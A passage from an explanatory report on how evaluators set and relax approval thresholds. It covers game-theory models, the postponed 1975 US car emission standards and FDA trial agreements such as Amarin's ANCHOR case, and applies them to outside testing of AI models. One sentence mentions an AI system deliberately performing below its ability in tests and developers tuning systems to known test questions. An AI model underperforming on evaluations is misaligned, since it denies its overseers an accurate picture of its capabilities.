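An evaluator can therefore lower its bar without breaking a promise. If it published the whole path beforehand, lowering the bar at −2 is what it promised to do. If it published only the initial bar, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it planned the reduction or gave in. McClellan finds that the same path can also arise when the evaluator cannot commit, so an evaluator might follow it in good faith without having announced anything. But on this path the bar never falls below the point where approval does more harm than good, while an evaluator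 that gives in has no such limit. Lowering the bar because a launch is near, when the evidence hasn't changed, doesn't fit the model.

McClellan assumes that the applicant cannot improve the product. That assumption matters because a developer that could make its model safer would have less reason to do so if it knew the bar would fall after bad results. A falling bar is a sensible way to keep information coming in about a finished product, but a poor way to reward safety effort.

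### Fast tracks and bars that jump up

Applicants often know more than the evaluator before testing starts. If the evaluator gave confident applicants the lower bar they would like, which seems reasonable, doubtful applicants would claim to be confident too.

When the confident applicant is confident enough, McClellan's solution is a fast track with a penalty. Applicants who say they are confident start with a low bar, which jumps up if their evidence falls to a set failure point. Suppose the fast track approves at a lead of 2 and ends at −2. An applicant who privately thinks its product is 80% likely to be good expects a 32% chance of losing the fast track. An applicant who claims to be confident but privately puts the probability at 20% expects a 68% chance, so the threat of a higher bar weighs about twice as heavily on it.

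The evaluator could reject products that fall off the track, but it doesn't need to. If the new bar is high enough that a doubtful applicant would quit, it deters lying as well as rejection would. It also lets a confident applicant who had bad luck continue. As the evidence reaches new lows, the evaluator can gradually lower the bar again without making lying attractive.

This arrangement does need commitment. When a confident applicant loses its place on the fast track, the higher standard is worse for both the applicant and the evaluator than the old one, so both would prefer not to raise it. But if applicants expect the evaluator not to raise the standard, the doubtful ones will take the fast track too. An evaluator can therefore be too lenient by leaving its standard unchanged, and someone watching only for reductions would miss this.

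A higher testing cost always hurts the evaluator when both sides have the same information, because applicants quit sooner. It can help when the applicant has private information, since only a confident applicant will want to pay. McClellan mentions this as a reason to make companies fund their own trials. An AI evaluator would have to weigh this benefit against the influence that the paying company may gain.

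### Tests that the applicant can fake

The discussion so far has assumed that test results are honest. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an evaluator whose tests a bad applicant can manipulate at a cost. The paper describes an employer with a worker on probation, and also mentions regulators who audit firms. At each moment the evaluator approves, rejects or continues testing. It also chooses how hard to look for two kinds of conclusive evidence: a pass, which a good applicant sometimes produces, and a failure, which a bad applicant sometimes produces unless it imitates a good one.

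If the tests are too strong, the bad applicant imitates, and the results say nothing about which type it is. This puts a limit on testing:

pass rate × (gain from approval) + failure rate × (loss from rejection) ≤ cost of imitation.

The bad applicant's gain from a faked pass and its loss from a failure are both relative to its current prospects. Suppose approval is worth 1 to it, rejection is worth −1, and imitation lowers its payoff by 1.6 per period. If its prospects are now worth 0, the rates at which the evaluator looks for passes and for failures can add up to at most 1.6 per period. If its prospects improve to 0.6, it would gain only 0.4 from a faked pass and lose 1.6 from a failure. The evaluator can then look for passes at a rate of up to 4 per period, or for failures at a rate of up to 1.

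An evaluator that cannot commit to future tests usually looks for only one kind of evidence at a time, whichever it can learn more from. The longer it goes without a result, the weaker the test becomes. When the evaluator is looking for failures, for example, each week without one improves a bad applicant's prospects and gives it more to lose, so the evaluator has to ease off to keep it from imitating a good one. If nothing turns up, the evaluator eventually looks for both kinds of evidence at the same constant rate until one appears. Once testing begins, it leads to the right decision, though sometimes after a long delay. But if the evaluator is already fairly sure whether the applicant is good or bad, it decides immediately and accepts the risk of a mistake.

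If the evaluator can commit in advance, its best policy is either to decide immediately or to run a test that never changes. In one such test, the evaluator looks for failures as hard as possible, and for passes just hard enough to leave a bad applicant indifferent about imitating a good one. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 1 and a maximum failure rate of 4, the pass rate is 0.44. If the product is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, and the first period produces neither a pass nor a failure, the probability that it is good rises to 97%. After a second such period it is 99.9%. The evaluator still doesn't approve without a pass, and a good applicant waits 2.25 periods for one on average.

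Approving at 97% looks sensible by then. But if a bad applicant expected approval after one quiet period, it would imitate a good one for that period, and the quiet would no longer be evidence that the applicant is good. So the evaluator has to continue a test that it has almost no remaining reason to run. Cetemen and Dilmé say that such a commitment may be hard to sustain. The other unchanging test, which looks only for passes, requires the evaluator not to reject an applicant even when it is almost certainly bad.

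Even the "no commitment" version assumes that a pass leads to approval and a failure to rejection. Cetemen and Dilmé compare this to a probationary contract that fixes the consequences of a formal assessment. If the evaluator can ignore the results, the same equilibria still hold for some parameter values, but for others both sides have to randomise. Assuming binding test results therefore leaves out a large part of the problem when an AI developer can release a system after a bad result.

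### Deadlines

Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, asks whether it helps to fix the end date of a testing period in advance, and names the certification of AI safety as one possible application. In the model, favourable evidence arrives at random if the product is good and never if it is bad. Strong applicants are fairly sure their product is good, while weak ones know it is bad. The review burdens both sides for as long as it lasts.

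Without commitment or a deadline, some weak applicants drop out at the start and others drop out gradually. The evaluator occasionally approves without evidence, just often enough to keep some weak applicants waiting. As time passes without evidence, the product becomes less likely to be good, and the evaluator rejects it once approval is no longer worthwhile.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a deadline. The evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one. Half the products are good. Evidence for a good product arrives at a rate of 1 per period, and strong applicants are 90% sure their product is good. Each period of review reduces the evaluator's payoff by 0.2, a strong applicant's by 0.3 and a weak applicant's by 0.25. In the best equilibrium for the evaluator, the review lasts up to 2.2 periods and is worth 0.31 to the evaluator.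 If the review must end after one period, and the evaluator has promised nothing about what it will do then, this value drops to 0.21 because the review ends before more weak applicants would have left.

If the evaluator promises to reject any product for which no evidence has arrived by the deadline, and never to approve without evidence before then, weak applicants have no chance and don't apply. The longest deadline that strong applicants will accept is about three periods, and the evaluator gets 0.35. A deadline can therefore help the evaluator if it comes with a promise to reject, but it hurts without one, as when a testing window simply ends at the planned launch.

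The promise is hardest to keep at the beginning. Since only strong applicants apply, the evaluator knows that each product is 90% likely to be good. Approving immediately would give it an expected payoff of 0.8, while testing as promised gives it about 0.62. The tests look unnecessary because the rule keeps weak applicants out, but if the evaluator skips the tests, weak applicants will come back. By the deadline, the probability that the product is good has fallen below one half, and the evaluator is happy to reject.

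A strict deadline can also drive away strong applicants. If waiting cost them 0.95 per period, they would not apply under the committed rule, and the rule would be worth nothing to the evaluator. If the weak applicants' cost also rose, say to 0.6, the arrangement without commitment would still be worth 0.31, because the chance of approval without evidence would keep strong applicants in the review. Honryo finds that, in general, the committed deadline is better for the evaluator when evidence arrives quickly compared with the strong applicant's costs, and can be worse when it arrives slowly. A strict deadline of a few weeks is therefore poorly suited to a safety test that takes months to produce useful evidence.

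### Evidence held back

The applicant may also control when evidence arrives. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models an interested party that chooses which tests to run and when, but must disclose whatever it finds. In this model, whether the party gains from delay depends on what it wants the evaluator to do.

A company that wants the evaluator to wait can gain a lot by running a weak test. Suppose a product is on the market and the regulator will recall it if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 60%. The probability is now 70%, so without new evidence the regulator will recall it. The company instead runs a test that either proves harm or lowers the probability to exactly 60%. The test proves harm a quarter of the time, and the product stays on the market the other three quarters. The regulator gains nothing on average, because at 60% it is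 indifferent about a recall. The company can repeat this as other bad news comes in.

If the company could commit to future tests, it would do even better by promising full disclosure at a later date, which gives the regulator a reason to wait. Without commitment, the promise is credible only when the company's and the regulator's interests are fairly close. Orlov and colleagues suggest this is one reason for companies to hand their trials to outside contractors. They predict outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but will come later.

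A company that wants quick approval is in a weaker position. An evaluator that expects more evidence soon will wait for it, which gives the company a reason to disclose it sooner. In equilibrium, the company runs all its tests and discloses everything immediately, and it can end up worse off than if it had been unable to disclose anything. For AI, this suggests that slow or weak evidence is a bigger concern after a release, when the developer wants to put off a withdrawal, than before one. But the prediction depends on the evaluator being able to delay the launch. If the launch date is fixed, a developer can gain by letting time run out.

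### How well the assumptions fit AI

All these models assume that the product stays the same. This is roughly true when an evaluator spends a few weeks testing a finished AI model for dangerous abilities, but much less true of safeguards, which developers change between rounds of testing. After a change, the old results are only partly relevant, so the lead in the worked example should move back towards its starting point. Otherwise a developer could keep credit for good results from a version that no longer exists, or be penalized for a flaw it has fixed.

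A bigger assumption is that the tests are honest. Henry and Ottaviani, McClellan, and Honryo assume that both sides see truthful results, and Orlov and colleagues assume that the company can't hide a result once it has one. An outside AI evaluator can trust its own measurements more than a developer's summary of internal ones, but it may not know which tests the developer ran and left out. Cetemen and Dilmé come closer to this situation because their model allows for imitation, such as a developer tuning an AI system to known test questions. But their evaluator has to know what imitation costs, and any result their tests produce is conclusive, which is true of few AI tests. Their model also doesn't cover an AI system that performs below its ability in tests without its developer's knowledge.

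Drug regulators can base their starting probability on records of many earlier trials, but nobody has a comparable record of AI models that turned out to be catastrophically dangerous. McClellan finds that the best bar, stated as a probability, doesn't depend on the starting probability, but the number of test results needed to reach it does. In the worked example, if two people agree to approve at 94% but one starts at 50% and the other at 20%, the first needs a lead of 4 and the second a lead of 6. They would also have to agree that a favourable result doubles the odds. Committing to particular test results is therefore probably more practical for AI than committing to a probability of safety.

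The assumption that the applicant has private information fits better, since a developer normally knows more about its model than an outsider who has had a few days with it. The assumption that the applicant pays for the testing fits only in part. An outside evaluator that uses its own staff and grants has less reason to ask for endless extra tests.

The approval models fit AI evaluation worst when the applicant quits. In all of them, a product without approval stays off the market, but most AI developers can leave an outside evaluation and release the model anyway. McClellan's evaluator lowers the bar to keep a promising product from being abandoned. An AI evaluator might lower it to keep access to a model that will be released regardless. The lower bar would then give the evaluator information but no longer protect the public.

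## US car emission standards of 1975 and their postponement

Unlike most AI developers, American carmakers in the 1970s could not refuse outside evaluation, because they could not legally sell a new car unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified that it met federal emission standards. Congress wrote the strictest of those standards into law years before the companies could build ordinary cars that met them, but the companies still won several postponements.

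### A number written into law

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of December 1970, the U.S. Congress required cars of model year 1975 to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 standards allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall 90% below measured 1971 levels by model year 1976. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within these limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. A company that sold uncertified cars faced a penalty of up to $10,000 per car.

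The law included an escape clause. From January 1972, a manufacturer could ask EPA to suspend the 1975 standards for one year, and EPA had 60 days to decide. It could agree only if it found that:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
- the industry had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the applicant had shown that effective technology would not be available in time;
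- neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other evidence indicated that such technology was available.

If EPA granted a suspension, it had to set interim limits at the strictest level it considered achievable, allowing for cost. A similar clause covered the nitrogen oxide standard for 1976.

Congress therefore controlled the threshold. EPA ran or supervised the tests and decided which cars could go on sale, but it could postpone each standard only once, for one year. The good-faith condition was meant to keep companies from getting a delay by doing too little, though EPA could enforce the condition only if it could tell how hard they had tried.

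### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied for a suspension on March 13, 1972, and by April 5 International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors had applied too. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, held hearings in April and refused all five applications on May 12. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the ruling in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed his decision, describes the evidence he had.

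Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and nobody had driven it 50,000 miles. The Academy had reported in January that the technology was not yet available, but that the larger manufacturers might meet the limits under certain conditions, such as a supply of gasoline with very little lead.

Ruckelshaus therefore had to predict how the cars of 1975 would perform. EPA estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford, it used a factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implied that the car would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA would estimate 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy would estimate 0.75. General Motors had done little testing of the catalyst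 EPA thought best, so EPA took the emissions of a General Motors engine without a catalyst and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work as well on that engine.

EPA also assumed that owners would replace the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, once in 50,000 miles. It later proposed a certification rule that allowed one replacement. Ruckelshaus thus kept the limits and the date partly by making the test easier.

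### Two ways of being wrong

The four American companies appealed, and on February 10, 1973 the court sent the case back to EPA. Judge Leventhal's opinion compares the consequences of two possible mistakes.

If EPA granted a delay that the companies didn't need, the air would be dirtier than necessary for a year. The Academy expected this effect to be small, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If EPA refused a delay that the companies needed, the companies might have no cars to sell. About one American job in seven depended on making cars. A refusal could even make the air worse if the new cars were so expensive and drove so badly that people kept their old ones.

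The court concluded that wrongly refusing a postponement was the greater risk, and it weighed the evidence accordingly. The companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable, and their test results were enough unless EPA could prove its predictions reliable. The court found too many unexplained assumptions in those predictions.

George Allen, an EPA official, had argued the opposite at the hearings. He said EPA could relax the standard later if it wrongly refused a suspension, but probably couldn't take back a suspension it had wrongly granted, because companies would have planned around it. The court replied that a late relaxation would also do damage. It added that EPA's power to shut down the car industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Senator Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown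 were near.

In its comparison, the court took as given the cars that companies had developed by 1973 and looked only at what would happen next. It did not consider whether the companies had done less work since 1970 because they expected relief. An evaluator reasons in the same way when it passes a result that falls just short of the threshold. In the court's defence, Congress had provided for a suspension before the companies started work, and engineers still had time to improve the 1975 cars. The court also thought that a one-year suspension would make it easier to hold to the standards in 1976.

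The court did think carefully about one incentive problem. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the government relaxed the standard at the last minute, it would probably choose a level that the slowest company could reach. Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter standard, and its cleaner cars would perform worse than its competitors'. A company that foresaw this would have a reason not to get ahead. In a footnote, the court considered requiring the slower company to build a share of its cars to the leader's standard, or having Congress compensate the leader, but it did not think EPA could count on either. It cited the problem as a reason to grant relief early.

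### The suspension and the later delays

After more hearings, Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 standards on April 11, 1973. He explained that fitting converters to every model at once could cause shortages and defects severe enough to disrupt the economy (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He set a strict interim standard for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, and a looser one for the rest of the country. The California standard would require converters on all passenger cars there, but most models elsewhere would not need them.

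| Grams per mile, 1975 test procedure | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National standard, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard outside California, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original standard for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Outside California, the interim limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were about half the 1974 limits but roughly four times the original 1975 ones. For California, Ford had proposed 1.2 grams of hydrocarbons and 17 of carbon monoxide, but Ruckelshaus required considerably lower limits. General Motors had offered lower figures than Ford, but only if EPA made the certification test much easier. So the suspension relaxed the standard but also committed both companies to mass-producing converters within two years.

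The court had said its ruling did not support further suspensions, because Congress meant the 1976 deadline to be absolute. But the one-year limit bound only EPA, and Congress could change the law. In 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to modify the Act's car emission provisions as part of an energy bill, according to a draft statement filed with the White House memo *Auto Emission Standards* (Loen and Leppert, 1975). *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers, attributes the delays to both Congress and the regulator.

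Lee and colleagues record that in 1977 Congress postponed the 90% cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and the cut in carbon monoxide to 1981. These standards took effect five and six years late. Congress also postponed the nitrogen oxide standard to 1981 and loosened it from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. In 1990 it required a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994. Since a 60% cut from 1.0 is 0.4, this seems to have restored the limit Congress first set for 1976, about eighteen years late.

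### Why a company might do less than it could

*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, models a company that can improve its product cheaply by starting early or expensively at the last minute. After the early work, the government decides whether to keep the standard or relax it.

Suppose each unit of improvement is worth 4 to society. An early improvement of F units costs F², and a late improvement of H units costs 2H². The best plan is 2 units early and 1 late, so the government sets a standard of 3 units. Meeting it this way costs the company 6 and is worth 12 to society.

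If the company does nothing early, meeting the standard costs 18, which is more than the improvement is worth. The government then does better by requiring only 1 unit of improvement, which costs the company 2. Skipping the early work saves the company 4 but reduces society's net benefit from 6 to 2.

If the company had made some early progress, the government would still want 1 more unit of late work, so it would set the relaxed standard at whatever the company had already achieved plus 1. Early work therefore doesn't reduce the late work the company has to do, and a company that is certain of relief does no early work.

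A company that is unsure whether it will get relief has a reason to prepare. It makes 1.5 units of early improvement, three quarters of the best amount, if the chance of relief is 50%, and 0.5 units if the chance is 90%.

Kleit argues that companies are usually unsure whether the government will enforce a standard, because parts of the government want different things. The agency prefers to enforce it, since the agency's budget and reputation depend on a committee of legislators who fought for the standard. The president cares about the whole country and may want to grant companies relief, but they don't know whether he can overrule the agency. Even a president who can overrule it may refuse relief at first, so that companies keep working on the next standard. The threat of enforcement is credible because the agency would enforce the standard even when doing so harmed the public. Rogoff's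 strict central banker has a similar effect.

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) also uses game theory to analyse the carmakers' behaviour. Kleit assumes that the government knows what improvements cost. When it doesn't, a company may gain by holding back results as well as effort, because the regulator can learn from a successful test that it can keep the standard or ask for more. A company might then avoid a promising line of research, or test it too little to prove anything.

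EPA was short of information in 1972. Ruckelshaus complained that the carmakers had seldom repeated tests or explained failures, and had driven only a few cars 20,000 miles or more. An earlier antitrust case had made the shortage worse. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum, which EPA tried to fill through its hearings between 1972 and 1975.

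The court's ruling made a lack of test evidence more useful to the companies. If no car had passed a 50,000-mile test, that counted towards showing that the technology was unavailable, even if the companies had run few such tests. The good-faith condition was supposed to stop companies from exploiting this. But Ruckelshaus had made no finding on good faith in 1972, and the 1969 case ended without a trial, so neither shows that the companies held back on purpose.

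### The converter came anyway

Kleit himself points out that the carmakers complained and won delays but did install emission controls. If they had been certain of relief, they would have done no early work on the controls. They introduced catalytic converters by 1975. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, finding that the regulation drove innovation in emission control. EPA helped by requiring unleaded gasoline for cars with converters, since lead damages the catalyst. The threat of enforcement clearly produced a lot of work, though perhaps less than a fully credible threat would have.

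It is harder to say whether the companies could have met the original deadline. The Academy's doubts suggest that at least some of the delay was a reasonable response to what engineers had learned. Yet Ruckelshaus accepted in 1973 that some alternative engines could achieve the cuts the law required. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell cars with new engines that needed no converter and polluted less than seemed possible with conventional ones. But nobody could build enough of them by 1975 to replace the conventional engine, in which American companies had invested billions of dollars.

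The court's fear that buyers would keep their old cars also looks exaggerated, at least for the standards that took effect. The California Air Resources Board later published an analysis of 1975 and of 1979 to 1981, when standards tightened sharply and required expensive new technology. It found only a minor effect on total new car sales. We can't infer from this what would have happened if EPA had enforced the original limits in 1975.

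In 1970 federal safety regulators made a similar demand of the same companies, ordering them to install automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, in the front seats by July 1973 and in all seats by July 1974. Lee and colleagues report that this programme progressed unevenly and, in the view of experts, failed to meet its goals. The economists Gerard and Lave think it did worse than the emission standards because its deadlines were less credible. The safety agency could move its own deadlines, while EPA depended on Congress for delays, so companies had more to gain by fighting the safety agency. Lee and colleagues think this explanation gives too little weight to the technology. They point out that carmakers had to develop these systems with their suppliers, and that a technology with a first working version is not necessarily ready for every car.

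## Drug approval and written agreements made before a trial

Drug companies worry that a regulator will ask for more after they have paid for a long trial, which is the moving-goalposts problem in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Since 1997, companies in the United States have had some protection against this. A company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, for a special protocol assessment, in which the company and the agency agree in writing on a trial's design before the trial starts.

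### What FDA agrees to

The company normally meets FDA first and then submits a complete trial plan, including the statistical analysis. FDA aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days, according to its guidance for companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018). An agreement covers the parts of the plan that determine whether the trial could support approval, such as its size, the patients it may enrol, the dose and the endpoints (the outcomes it measures). If FDA does not agree, the company may still run the trial and hope that the results persuade the agency later.

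FDA does not promise to approve the drug, even if the trial meets every endpoint. It still reviews the whole application, which may reveal unexpected harms. In an early version of their paper, Henry and Ottaviani describe US drug regulation as a commitment to a procedure but not to an approval standard. A written agreement goes a little further because it also settles what FDA will accept as a sound test.

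Once the trial has begun, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company and FDA can agree on a change in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" that matters for judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has come to light since testing began.

The second ground is an escape clause. FDA's examples include new data that cast doubt on an agreed endpoint, safety concerns about the drug or its class, and false or missing information from the company. A change of staff or a tighter budget would not qualify. But the law requires only that someone identified the issue after testing began, and FDA accepts that reevaluating existing knowledge, as well as new data, can undermine an agreement.

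FDA also decides for itself whether the condition has been met. It must give the company written reasons and offer a meeting, and the company can appeal to more senior FDA officials. FDA has seldom used the clause. The guidance reports more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016, with fewer than 1% rescinded. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (Rosebraugh, 2015), a sworn statement by an FDA office director, reports ten rescissions in about 1,000 agreements over seven years. The two counts cover different periods, but both give a rate of about 1% or less. The risk of rescission is probably higher for a company whose trial succeeds, since FDA has little need to rescind an agreement after a failed trial.

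The first ground would let FDA and the company agree in writing, halfway through the trial, to accept an easier endpoint without breaking the law on these agreements. FDA expects such changes to improve the trial, and the drug must still meet the legal standard for approval. Even so, the agreement protects the company from a stricter FDA much more than it protects the public from a more lenient one.

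### Amarin and the ANCHOR trial

Amarin, a small drug company, makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid from fish oil. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted approval for people whose triglycerides remained fairly high despite taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs.

In July 2009 Amarin and FDA had signed an agreement on ANCHOR, a 12-week trial in this group that would measure how far Vascepa lowered triglycerides. Doctors wanted lower triglycerides mainly because they expected fewer heart attacks and strokes to follow, but counting those takes a much larger and longer trial. ANCHOR therefore used triglycerides as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Before accepting the application, FDA also required Amarin to enroll half the patients for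 REDUCE-IT, a second trial that would count heart attacks and similar events. Amarin later said that meeting this condition took more than $100 million and over 16 months.

ANCHOR succeeded. Vascepa lowered triglycerides by 21.5% compared with a placebo, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

Meanwhile, other researchers had been testing whether different triglyceride-lowering drugs prevented heart disease in patients on statins. The results of three trials came out in March 2010, December 2011 and March 2013. The last and largest had 25,673 patients. In each trial the drug lowered triglycerides but did not significantly reduce heart attacks and similar events.

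In October 2013 FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether it should approve Vascepa for the second group before REDUCE-IT had finished. Rosebraugh records that the committee voted nine to two against approval. Thirteen days after the meeting, FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement because it was no longer confident enough that lowering triglycerides would reduce heart disease in these patients.

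Amarin (2013) replied that the committee would have favoured approval if FDA had asked it to vote on the use the agreement covered. Amarin took that use to be lowering triglycerides, which Vascepa did, but FDA cared about triglycerides only as a predictor of heart disease. Amarin also argued that the drugs in the failed trials belonged to other classes and worked differently.

One earlier trial, in Japan, did favour Amarin. Within five years, 2.9% of patients who took a statin with Vascepa's active ingredient had a major coronary event, compared with 3.5% of those who took a statin alone. FDA answered that doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and that much of the benefit was in unstable angina, a diagnosis that depends partly on judgement. The drug had also lowered triglycerides by only about 5 percentage points more than the statin alone. If it prevented heart disease, it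 may have done so in some other way, in which case triglycerides would still have been a poor predictor of its benefit.

Amarin cut its workforce by half that October. It also warned that it might struggle to finish REDUCE-IT without the sales it had expected from the second use. FDA had therefore put at risk the trial that could settle the question when it rescinded the agreement. In January 2014 the reviewing division refused to reinstate the agreement. In September FDA's Office of New Drugs rejected another appeal, and Amarin's shares fell 23.7% in a day, according to The Pharma Letter's *Amarin plunges as FDA denies appeal on ANCHOR trial SPA* (2014). In April 2015 FDA declined to approve the second use and told Amarin that REDUCE-IT could supply the missing evidence.

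Amarin then sued on free speech grounds, not to restore the agreement. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and more than half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were for the second group. The company wanted to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results without risking prosecution. In August 2015 a federal court declared that it could, as long as what it said was truthful and not misleading (Justia's *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015)). The two sides settled in March 2016.

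### Did FDA learn something or move the goalposts?

There is a fairly strong case that FDA changed its position because it had learned something new. The new evidence came from other companies' drugs and did not depend on how ANCHOR turned out. FDA had nothing obvious to gain from a refusal, and it consulted outside experts in public. It eventually applied the same reasoning to two rival drugs, Trilipix and Niaspan, by removing their approval for use alongside statins.

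FDA's timing is harder to defend. It amended the ANCHOR agreement in May 2010, two months after the first of the three trials reported, and kept the triglyceride endpoint. The rival drugs kept their approvals until April 2015, a year and a half after Amarin lost its agreement. Rosebraugh explains that FDA was waiting for the larger trials before deciding about those drugs, but that doesn't explain the two years between the last result and the removal of their approvals. FDA seems to have found it easier to refuse a new approval than to withdraw an existing one.

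FDA's guidance at the time didn't explain when the agency might rescind an agreement. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars* reports that a later draft was the first to do so. The first example in the final version, data that undermine an agreed endpoint, matches Amarin's case almost exactly. Companies that signed later had a much better idea of the risk that FDA would rescind their agreements.

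Amarin did finish REDUCE-IT, and in 2018 it reported that major cardiovascular events were about 25% less frequent with Vascepa than with the placebo. In December 2019 FDA approved the drug for reducing that risk in certain patients on statins. The benefit was similar whether or not a patient's triglycerides had fallen to a normal level, which supports FDA's doubts about the surrogate. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo did harm and made Vascepa look better than it was. NEJM (2013), a blog of the New England Journal of Medicine, reported that committee members had already raised a similar worry about ANCHOR, where "bad" cholesterol rose by 9% in the placebo group. If the benefit is real, FDA was right about the endpoint, but patients waited six years longer for an approved treatment.

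### Approving first and confirming later

FDA can also set thresholds in stages, approving a drug on weaker evidence and requiring a stronger trial once it is on the market. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a surrogate measure or early outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

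Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the second stage can take. FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which FDA took as a sign that babies would be healthier. The results of the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,700 women, did not come out until 2019. They showed no reduction in premature births and no improvement in the babies' health.

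FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market, and FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. By then Makena had been on sale for twelve years, the last four after the failed trial.

Before approval, delay costs the company sales, so it has a reason to produce evidence quickly. After approval, the company earns money while the confirmatory trial runs and may lose that income when the results arrive. The burden of acting also moves from the company to FDA, which has to withdraw a product that patients and doctors may believe in.

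Congress addressed both problems in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, much as it had required Amarin to enrol half of REDUCE-IT's patients. It must set conditions for the trial by the time of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and they now break the law if they fail to pursue the trial with due diligence. The act also replaced the long formal hearing on withdrawing approval with a faster procedure, in which the company can meet the head of FDA and appeal in writing.

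Even so, an accelerated approval doesn't lapse when a company misses the completion date. FDA still has to decide to withdraw it. If approvals expired unless the company produced the evidence, the burden of delay would fall back on the company, but patients could also lose a useful drug because a trial had recruited slowly.

### Deadlines for the regulator

FDA has also promised to decide on drug applications by a certain date. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the agency tries to finish them within target times. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the targets after 1997 as 10 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA aims to meet the deadline for 90% of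 new drugs, though no law compels it to.

Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines affected drug safety. Using approval times for new drugs that FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, they checked whether the timing of approvals changed after the deadlines came in, and compared the later safety records of drugs approved at different points. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely to leave the market or need serious safety warnings as drugs approved faster or after the deadline, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. The drugs approved in those two months included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

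Hurried reviews could explain this, but so could drugs that were hard to assess, since a reviewer with doubts is likely to use all the available time. If difficulty were the whole explanation, though, drugs approved after the deadline should have done badly too, and they didn't. The FDA may have used the extra months to resolve its doubts, which would also suggest that time matters. But serious safety withdrawals are rare, so a few misclassified drugs could change the ratio considerably.

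When the study came out, Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk.

The FDA can meet a review deadline by either approving or refusing a drug, so the deadline doesn't formally lower the standard for approval. In practice, it may weaken the review, because a reviewer with a vague worry and two weeks left is less likely to find evidence that would justify a refusal.

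### What made written agreements workable

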